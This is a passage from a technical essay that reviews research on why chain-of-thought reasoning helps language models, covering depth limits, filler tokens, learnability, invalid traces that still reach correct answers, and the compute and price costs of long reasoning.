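The theorems also apply to inputs that grow without bound. At any single input length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer. Merging a thousand rules in pairs takes ten rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. The theorems therefore don't rule out such a model solving a grade-school word problem of two to eight steps in one pass. Chains of thought still greatly raise accuracy on those problems, so lack of depth can't be the whole reason they help.

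The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Feng and colleagues' experiments are encouraging. They trained small transformers on the two mathematical tasks and two dynamic-programming tasks. Three-layer models that wrote a chain of thought were almost perfect on all four, even when the chain ran to about 500 tokens, while models of up to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. But the training data spelled out every step of a correct method. Training can also fail to find weights that would solve a problem in a single pass. Pan and colleagues describe a finding by Yao and colleagues that the amount of data needed to learn unwritten reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps.

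### Tokens without content

If extra tokens help only by giving the network more computation, their content shouldn't matter, and a row of dots might work as well as a chain of thought. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by placing meaningless filler tokens between the question and the answer. They trained a small transformer (34 million parameters, four layers) on a task chosen to suit filler, because earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from it.

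In this task, 3SUM, the model must determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit is added separately and any tens are dropped. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last two items add up to 90, and adding 10 gives 00, so the answer is yes. There are six pairs to check. The model can compute one pair's sum at each dot in one layer, then use the next layer to check for a third item that brings the total to zero. At the answer position, it can then check whether there was a match at any dot. It can process all the pairs at once because no pair's calculation depends on another's result.

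With filler, the model got every problem right. Without it, the model failed even after five times as much training, and the gap widened as the lists grew longer. On a second task, a model with filler reached 94% accuracy. But learning to use filler was hard, because the training data had to include written chains that broke the problem into the same independent pairs. The model did not learn to use filler from chains whose later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning.

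Filler dots cannot replace a chain of thought on a truly serial problem. Their content is fixed in advance, so the network processes them all in the same pass, which makes the computation wider but no deeper. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of filler tokens, a transformer stays inside TC⁰. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that that many tokens also let it solve every problem in TC⁰. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the result hardly depends on the type of attention or the width of the model, and with constant precision the limit becomes AC⁰. Both papers find that running the same layers repeatedly does add depth. On the five-object puzzle, a model that has run out of layers should therefore benefit from a thousand written rows but not from a thousand dots.

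### Taking the chain away from a trained model

These theorems concern the best possible weights for a task. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) instead studies what a particular model, however it was trained, can do without the content of its chain. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach on that task, and proves three results about every transformer with fixed depth and log precision.

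Replacing the chain with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler or a copy of the question, cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling. If a model beats the ceiling with its chain, no shallow process can closely imitate its chains. For a model that scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the distance between the real and imitated chains must be at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single pass can read the answer from a completed chain, so all the serial work beyond a fixed number of steps happens in the chain. None of this requires the chain to be readable or faithful.

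To test these claims, He and colleagues needed a task with a known limit on how well shallow circuits can do. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which include all four rules in the table above. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ in a slightly stronger sense than usual, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better on long random lists of these rules than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60 (1.67%). This is because inserting random rearrangements that cancel out turns any particular list into a random one, so a circuit that beat guessing on random lists could be used to solve every list.

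Small four-layer transformers that wrote out a chain of thought solved every list of up to 128 rules. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. On lists of 32 rules, models also trained by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them. Models trained to answer without a chain could track about 8 rules with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight, which is good evidence that depth limits what a trained network does in one pass.

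Other results fit the theory less well than He and colleagues claim. Models trained to write only every few results did no better than guessing, although a model can easily combine a few rules in one pass. The theorems do not predict that failure, so it probably comes from training. On another set of 60 rearrangements, models trained without a chain scored only 25% on the longest lists, even though a shallow circuit could score 100%.

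The same problem affects the tests on larger models. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest scored 62% on lists of four rules with its full chain, and no model scored above 3% without one. But without a chain, the models did equally badly on sets of rules that a shallow circuit can handle. Four rules also need only two rounds of merging, so something other than the ceiling evidently kept the models from doing this unfamiliar task in one pass.

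He and colleagues also removed chains on real mathematics problems, where the limit on accuracy without a chain is unknown. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Without their chains, the four models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. These experiments show that the models depend on what their chains contain. They don't show that the problems the models failed without chains require serial computation. A model can fail on a problem that some shallow circuit would solve, and it may fail because it rarely saw filler in place of its reasoning during training.

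### Written and latent reasoning

Models can also do more serial computation without writing out steps, either through latent designs such as Coconut or by running the same layers several times, as looped models do. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare written and latent reasoning by treating a problem as a graph of small operations, some of which depend on the results of others.

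A written chain can work through the graph one operation at a time, so its length depends on the total number of operations. Latent reasoning can carry out all the operations at one level together, so the number of rounds depends only on the number of levels. For example, merging 1,024 rules in pairs takes 1,023 operations but only ten levels. The network must grow with the graph, however, because its hidden states have to hold all of a level's results at once. With a number of rounds proportional to log n, latent reasoning can solve every problem in TC¹, which is defined like TC⁰ except that circuit depth may grow with log n. A model that writes the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, so latent reasoning is strictly stronger if the two classes differ, as most researchers expect.

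Xu and Sato count steps rather than operations. This favours looped models, because each loop counts as one step even though it processes the whole sequence again. They defend counting steps as a measure of waiting time, since modern chips handle such parallel work efficiently.

Written reasoning has an advantage over deterministic latent reasoning because the model can sample tokens at random. In counting problems, such as finding how many ways a map can be coloured, random sampling can sometimes give a reliable estimate when an exact count would take far too long. Xu and Sato prove that a model that samples its chain can make such estimates on problems where deterministic latent reasoning cannot. The advantage seems to come from the randomness rather than the words, so a latent model with random noise might share it.

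Latent reasoning also needs more steps on harder problems. The theorems of He and colleagues extend to it, and a fixed number of latent steps has the same computational limit as a single pass. A vector's larger capacity may reduce the number of steps, but on a serial problem that number must still grow with the input.

### What large models manage without written steps

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured how well two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer when not allowed to write any reasoning, both with and without filler between the question and the answer. One task gives a short chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

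| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add to it (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54 → 72 | not given |
| Recall two numbers and add them (two atomic numbers) | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

*Accuracy in per cent, without filler and with it.*

Without written steps, models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more fail at least about half the time on sums that many schoolchildren could do on paper. Unlike the models of 2023, they also answer more accurately when given filler, without any training to use it. Brauer and colleagues cite similar results by Greenblatt for commercial models, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked facts. But a large Qwen 3 model improved only slightly on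 the letter task and not at all on addition.

The gain from filler on the equations is consistent with the theory, even though each operation needs the result of the one before. Filler adds no depth, so the four operations must already fit within the model's layers, and the failures without filler must have a cause other than insufficient depth. Brauer and colleagues' analysis of DeepSeek V3's internals supports this. With filler, the interim values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

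These scores may also overstate how much serial work the network does internally. A model can link the start of a question directly to its answer because the two often occur together in the training data. Pan and colleagues report that in one study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions open to such shortcuts.

Work by Biran and colleagues, which both papers describe, suggests one way a model can run out of layers long before it reaches the theoretical limit. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" in one pass, a model must first identify the singer and then look up his mother. If it identifies the singer too late, too few layers remain for the second lookup. Biran and colleagues copied the internal state from a late layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing the singer's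 name has much the same effect, because the name is then available from the first layer of the next pass.

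## Why written steps make a task easier to learn, and whether they must be correct

Large models fail at some short problems that their layers should be able to handle, so limited depth can't fully explain why written steps help. The second main explanation is that written steps make a task easier to learn. A network with enough layers for a computation may still never learn it, because training text rarely puts a question next to an answer that is several steps away. The small steps in between appear far more often. A model that has learned those steps can write them out in order and reach an answer it never learned directly.

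### Joining facts that never appear together

An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but the article on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to argue that a chain of thought helps when training text is "local", meaning that closely related things appear together and distantly related things don't. By first writing that the capital of France is Paris, a model replaces a question it has hardly ever seen with two it has seen often. In symbols, if A affects C only through B, then

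P(C | A) = sum over all values of B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

A model can learn both factors on the right even if A and C never occur in the same text.

To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds. Each was a network of 100 randomly linked variables, all either 0 or 1, and each variable's chance of being 1 depended on the variables that pointed to it. For each world, they trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million samples. A sample listed the values of one variable and some of its near neighbours, in lines such as "X42=1". The researchers also chose 25 pairs of variables in each world that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never let both variables in a pair appear in the same sample. They then gave the model the value of one variable in a pair and asked how likely the other was to be 1.

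When the model first wrote values for other variables, its estimates were significantly closer to the true probabilities than when it answered immediately. It did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ones that connect the pair. Irrelevant variables did not help. Without useful steps, the model tended to answer with how often the target variable was 1 overall, as if it were ignoring the other variable in the pair.

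The benefit of written steps largely disappeared when each training sample contained almost every variable, and also when the samples grouped variables by the links of a different network, so that the variables that appeared together had little to do with each other. Direct answers were almost perfect for pairs the model had seen together. With written steps, a model trained on local samples matched the true probabilities closely after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on complete samples, with no pairs held back, needed more than three times as much training to do as well with direct answers.

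Prystawski and colleagues also proved a simple case of this result, for variables in a single line and a model trained only on adjacent pairs. The proof assumes the model gives every value equal probability where it has no data. A direct estimate for two distant variables then contains no information about how they are related, while an estimate built link by link keeps some of the true relationship.

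It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary text. By this argument, written steps should help with questions that link facts from different documents, but Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a dataset of such questions.

### Parity, one bit at a time

In the artificial worlds, the model joined steps it had learned separately. Training examples can also show the steps already joined, which can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, used a version in which only k of the string's n bits matter, and the model has to learn from examples which k bits those are.

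Suppose there are five bits, and only the first, second and fourth count. For the string 0 1 0 1 0, an example without steps gives only the answer, 0. An example with steps also gives the running result.

| What the model learns to write | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Bit 1, which is 0 | 0 |
| Second step | The previous result, 0, and bit 2, which is 1 | 1 |
| Answer | The previous result, 1, and bit 4, which is 1 | 0 |

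Answers alone give a model little help in learning parity, because a nearly correct guess about which bits count predicts the answer no better than a completely wrong one. If the model has found all but one of the bits that count, the parity of the bits it has found still matches the answer only half the time. Training makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error, but here almost no small change reduces it, so the model has to find the whole set at once. With 100 bits, of which 20 count, there are more than 10²⁰ possible sets.

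Written steps break the task into 20 small searches. In each one, the model is given the running result so far and has to find one more bit among 100. The right bit predicts the next result every time, while a wrong one predicts it half the time. After 20 examples, any particular wrong bit has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting them all.

Wen and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer with one layer. The network can represent the parity function without steps, so the difficulty is in learning it. If training has limited memory and makes a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k without steps, but only slightly faster than n with them.

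Standard small transformers behaved the same way. On strings of 30 bits, the number of examples needed without steps rose exponentially as the number of bits that affected the answer went from one to four. On strings of 100 bits, a network with one layer and one attention head failed to learn the task from ten million examples without steps when four bits affected the answer. With steps, it learned the task even when all 100 bits affected the answer.

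The limit on repeated training matters a great deal, because the answers alone contain enough information to identify the hidden bits. A computer could work them out with linear algebra from little more than n examples. Wen and colleagues found that most of their networks could learn from answers alone, on strings of 20 bits of which six counted, if they went through the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. With steps, five passes were enough. Oddly, a network trained on answers alone succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. The steps therefore make the solution much easier to find in training, but they aren't always necessary. Writing the steps also requires knowing which bits count.

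Evidence from real text is indirect. When Qwen2-7B was given grade-school problems with worked solutions, its attention focused on fewer earlier tokens than when it was given the same problems with only the answers. This fits the idea that each written step depends on only a small part of what came before it, but it doesn't measure how many examples the model needed to learn the steps.

### From short problems to longer ones

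Learning to write steps is most useful if the model can then solve problems longer than those it trained on. The theorems about computing power show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) proves that ordinary training can find such weights for one family of tasks.

The tasks give a starting state and a list of actions, and the model writes the state after each action. They include the five-object puzzle, which is probably outside TC⁰. Earlier proofs about learning had covered only tasks within TC⁰, such as parity. The new proof assumes a one-layer network that gets no signal for token positions and is trained by gradient descent on artificial data showing every step correctly.

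How well the model handles lists of actions longer than those it trained on depends on the task. On a dial with six positions, only one rotation moves the pointer from position 2 to position 5. On tasks like this, a model trained on short lists can handle far longer ones. If the model instead tracks one object among five, 24 different rearrangements move that object from position 2 to position 5, and the model succeeds only on lists up to a fixed multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention. With the dial, the model learns to focus sharply on the action it needs next, while with the rearrangements some of its attention goes to other actions in the text, which are more numerous in longer lists.

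A model can overcome this limit by training on chains it has written itself. In each round, it trains on its own solutions to problems of one length and learns to solve problems twice as long, so ten rounds multiply the length by about a thousand. The proof covers lengths up to a maximum set by the size of the model's representation, and experiments with small transformers agreed with it. The proof doesn't cover tasks where the model must also decide what the steps should be.

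However, a model may also need to learn how steps combine. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, trained models to apply several operations to a string of text, with different rules for passing results from one operation to the next. Models trained on chains of operations could recombine them in new and longer problems, and did so better than models trained on each operation alone. When the researchers left an operation out of the reinforcement-learning stage, training on that operation alone did not make up for the omission; the model needed examples of it used with other operations.

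### How errors add up

Longer chains also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If every step must be right and errors occur independently, the chance of a correct chain is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step gets all 100 steps of a 100-step chain right about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
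|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Chance that every step is right.*

Catching errors changes these figures considerably. A model that makes an error in one step out of 100 but repairs nine out of ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% accurate per step, so it completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. If it repairs only half, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

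Real errors are not independent, and steps can become less reliable as problems get longer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems of up to 15 operations. The model trained on correct chains answered 98.8% of the 15-operation problems correctly, or about 99.9% per operation. At that rate it should have answered about 98% of the 23-operation problems correctly, but it answered only 58%. Compounding errors explain very little of that drop. The steps became much less reliable once the problems were longer than any in training.

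The calculation also assumes that every error makes the answer wrong, which isn't true either. This raises the question of how much the correctness of the steps matters.

### Training on steps from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training models on irrelevant steps. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The steps came from logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of reachable cells and always explores next from the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The log records each cell that A* adds to the list and each one it finishes with. A program can replay such a log and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or leads to a different path from the model's answer.

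They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group of models learned only the final path, and a second learned the correct log followed by the path. A third group learned "swapped" logs, in which each maze came with the log of an unrelated maze followed by its own correct path. The researchers tested every model on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Three types (Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first) have no loops, and two (Drunkard's walk and Searchformer) look more like caves.

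| Training mazes and steps | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no log | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct log | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped log | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct log | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped log | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

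*Mazes solved, in per cent.*

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct logs, and much better on the cave-like mazes. Both groups did far better than models trained only on the path. In a smaller experiment that mixed the two kinds of log, swapping a few lowered accuracy, but swapping more eventually raised it to the level of correct logs or above. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the steps need to be consistent but not necessarily correct.

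Models trained on correct logs also solved some mazes with invalid logs. On mazes of the type used in training, 2% of the Wilson model's correct answers and 19% of the Searchformer model's came with invalid logs. Reinforcement learning then raised the Searchformer model's accuracy on that type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

A log from another maze cannot hold intermediate results for the current one. It probably works more like filler tokens, which add no depth to the computation. The model may also need the log less than it appears to, because it writes the answer as a long series of moves, one at a time, and can do some serial work as it writes them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, speculate that the extra tokens help the model fit the solutions. The logs would then be an aid to training rather than a method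 the model follows.

### Checking the steps of word problems

Puduppully and colleagues took their word problems from iGSM, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues that imitates grade-school mathematics. A problem might state how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each type a manatee has, then ask for the total number of organs in one marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. Because a program generates each problem, another program can check whether every step uses the right quantities, defines them in the right order and calculates correctly.

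The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, changing only the chain that came with each problem. Besides swapping chains between problems, they scrambled the tokens in the first part of a chain and left the later sentences intact. They also trained a model to give only the answer.

| Chain in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
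|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

*Correct answers, in per cent. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%.*

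According to the paper's abstract, models trained on swapped chains keep high accuracy on problems of the length they trained on, but the model with no chain did better. Most of the problems in the first column are short, and both models solved nearly all of those with up to four operations. At 15 operations, correct chains helped a great deal, while swapped chains gave no benefit and left the model close to the score for always answering 0.

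The unfamiliar mazes had a different structure but the same size, while the harder word problems needed more operations in sequence. This plausibly explains the different results, as Puduppully and colleagues also suggest. Irrelevant steps can help as long as the network can do the work without storing interim results. Once the task needs more sequential work than fits in one pass, the steps have to carry information about the problem.

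The scrambled chains show that this information does not have to be readable. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 25% for the model with no chain, though the checker rejected every chain it wrote. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that reading them as English may not reveal that state. The scrambled block still contains names and values that later passes can use. However, most of the chain was also intact, and the checker rejects a whole chain for a single flaw, so its rejections do not show that the chains were meaningless.

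Puduppully and colleagues then examined the model trained only on correct chains. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid chain rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Slightly over half of the invalid chains at 23 operations had consistent symbols and correct arithmetic, so their faults could be found only by comparing them with the problem. Usually, a step used the wrong quantity. In one chain, the model multiplied a cheetah's organ count by the number of cells in a different organ, but the answer was still correct because the count was 0.

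Correct answers despite a wrong step are common partly because of how the benchmark works. Multiplying by zero cancels earlier mistakes, and with only 23 possible values, different quantities are often equal. In 377 of the correct answers at 23 operations, a step used the wrong quantity but the chain otherwise looked fine. Of these, 234 were correct because the step involved or produced the right value anyway, and 119 because the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In ordinary arithmetic with larger numbers, more of these errors would presumably have led to wrong answers.

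Valid chains also remained a good sign of a correct answer. By the paper's counts, 94% of the valid chains for 23-operation problems came with a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. The model was weaker than the one it was meant to reproduce. It gave a correct answer with a valid chain on 39.7% of the 23-operation problems, compared with the 76.8% Ye and colleagues reported, and doubling the training hardly changed that. A better model might write fewer invalid chains, though the rise with problem length could well remain.

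The same study weakens one of the arguments that these models plan ahead. Ye and colleagues had noted that their models calculated only the quantities needed to answer a question. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on chains that calculated everything, only 40% of its chains for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after standard training. They also changed which quantity a problem asked for. On 20-operation problems, this raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps led toward the original question. The models had evidently learned part of their apparent planning from how the training questions were posed. But more than 96% of the correct answers to the changed questions still had no unnecessary steps, so the models were selecting the relevant quantities to some extent.

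### Whether this applies to large reasoning models

The models in these experiments were small, started from random weights and were trained on only one task. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly from them to the most advanced systems is unwarranted. Researchers use such models because nobody can mechanically check dozens of pages of ordinary English, and nobody outside the developers knows what data a large model was trained on. Kambhampati is an author of the maze study, the word-problem study and the position paper, so the three aren't independent.

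Some evidence comes from pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the maze task and report largely consistent results. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large model on long chains of thought and found that mistakes in the chains had little effect on its performance, while the chains' overall structure was critical. Puduppully and colleagues describe a similar finding about prompts by Wang and colleagues, in which worked examples with wrong steps keep most of their benefit as long as the steps stay relevant and in a sensible order.

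These results concern the examples a model learns from, and are much weaker evidence about the chain it later writes. A pretrained model can already do a good deal of mathematics, so flawed examples can teach it to write at length, check its work and try another approach, and it can then produce correct steps of its own. The word-problem models had to learn everything from the examples, and their accuracy on long problems collapsed when the examples were irrelevant. When He and colleagues replaced finished chains with filler, they found that large models also depend on the content of their own chains, at least on hard problems.

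A chain can matter to the answer and still contain errors. An outcome reward doesn't penalise a wrong step if the final answer is right. Puduppully and colleagues describe a finding by Uesato and colleagues that models trained only on final answers got about as many grade-school problems wrong as models trained on every step, but reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve accuracy, but they object to treating them as a meaningful account of how the model reached its answer, and to words such as "thinking" that encourage people to do so. The experiments partly support them, because a right answer doesn't guarantee right steps, especially on problems harder than those in training. The experiments give much less support to the idea that correct steps are unimportant, since correct chains allowed the small models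 to solve long word problems. To find out how often large models reach right answers through wrong steps, researchers would need problems that those models cannot solve without writing out steps, in a form that lets a program check every step.

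## What reasoning costs, and when more of it stops helping

A provider has to compute every step a model writes, including wrong or unnecessary ones. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a one-line answer, so most of the expense and wait can come from text the user never reads.

### What one more token costs

To produce a token, the network multiplies each weight it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total, so a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which parts of each layer are split into separate blocks and only a few blocks process any one token. DeepSeek-R1's base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). One token therefore takes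 about 74 billion operations, and a chain of 10,000 tokens takes about 740 trillion. This rule of thumb leaves out attention, which matters more in long chains because its work grows with the square of the length.

Long chains also take up memory, because the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. Each token then needs about a quarter of a megabyte, and a chain of 10,000 tokens needs about 2.5 gigabytes on top of the weights. Each user's chain needs its own storage, so a chip can serve fewer users when chains are longer. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects long texts of this kind to strain capacity most and raise the price of the best models.

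Longer reasoning also takes more time, because the model writes one token at a time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured 54 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take about three minutes.

Providers charge by the token and count thinking tokens as output, so customers pay for the reasoning even when they see only a summary of it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the output count for Claude models includes the reasoning. One of his test prompts produced 1,998 output tokens, took 23.8 seconds and cost 10 cents. Output also costs more than input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

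### Two models on the same competition problems

The DeepSeek team gave R1 and GPT-4o, a model not trained to reason at length, 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 output tokens and solved 24.7%. Neither model is sold at Claude Fable 5.2's price, but applying that price to both shows how much the difference in length alone would cost.

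| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per problem | 711 | 8,793 | 12.4 |
| Problems solved | 24.7% | 61.8% | 2.5 |
| Cost per problem at $40 per million tokens | $0.028 | $0.352 | 12.4 |
| Cost per problem solved | $0.115 | $0.569 | 4.9 |
| Writing time at 54 tokens per second | 13 seconds | 163 seconds | 12.4 |

R1's costs are slightly understated here, because the 8,793 tokens cover only its chain of thought, while the 711 tokens cover GPT-4o's whole response. On these figures, each additional problem solved costs about 87 cents. That is very little for an answer someone needs, but it would matter for a service that handles millions of routine questions.

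The two models differ in their training as well as in how many tokens they use, so the comparison doesn't show that using twelve times as many tokens caused the gain. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built from the same base model as R1, scored 39.2%, so a model without R1's training in reasoning already closes about two fifths of the gap.

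In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. When both wrote chains of about the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came with chains about 30 times as long. The training still mattered, because it taught the model to use the extra length well.

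R1 writes more for harder problems. The DeepSeek team sorted the competition problems by how often R1 solved them. R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the simplest and more than 18,000 on the hardest, while a question such as 1 + 1 took fewer than 100. These counts include only chains that reached correct answers, so long failed attempts do not explain the pattern. At $40 per million tokens, the chain for a very hard problem costs over 72 cents and the chain for a simple one under 28. The model learned to adjust its length during reinforcement learning, without anyone setting a budget for each problem.

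### One long chain or many short ones

Tokens can also go into several separate attempts. In majority voting, the software samples many responses to one question and returns the most common final answer. The attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the cost of the output tokens grows with the number of attempts.

Voting over 64 samples per problem raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On the larger set of competition problems, voting over 16 samples barely improved its score, even though 16 responses of 711 tokens total 11,376, more than R1 used. The DeepSeek team attributes this to the independence of the samples, since a model can notice an error and go back within one long chain but starts over with each new sample.

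The quality of the individual attempts matters too, because voting selects the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its wrong answers all differ, a large vote will almost always be right. But if it is right 10% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong. Voting should therefore help most when a model is often right but unreliable, and the DeepSeek team's results for other models fit this.

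| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

*Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, in per cent.*

The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 24 points. Voting therefore works well with long chains of thought, and GPT-4o's result is a poor guide to how well it works in general. R1 sometimes gets stuck on a wrong approach, which a fresh attempt may avoid. In 64 attempts, R1 found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of the problems, and voting chose the right answer on most of those.

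Voting over 64 answers is an expensive way to gain seven points, though. If R1's AIME chains were about as long as its chains on the competition set, one answer would cost about 35 cents at the price above, and a vote of 64 would cost about $22.50. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two more correct answers.

### What longer chains buy

Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which means that each doubling of length adds about the same number of points. Ord finds that 100 times as much computation at the time of use often takes a reasoning model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark. He sees this slope in OpenAI's chart for o1 on the AIME, in results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In that range,

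accuracy in per cent ≈ constant + 30 × log₁₀(tokens)

so each doubling adds about nine points. If going from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 adds nine points, the next nine take another 4,000 tokens, and the nine after that take another 8,000. The straight line is only the middle of an S-shaped curve, which has to flatten as accuracy approaches 100%. Ord also notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

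Effort settings show the same diminishing returns in a commercial model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results at five settings for an index that covers office work, programming, science and general knowledge. (OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.)

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for all tasks (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
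| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium took under a million extra tokens per point gained, while raising it from high to maximum took about 14 million per point and more than doubled the time. The token counts include code, commands and finished documents, so they overstate the amount of reasoning, but the effort setting is the only thing that changed.

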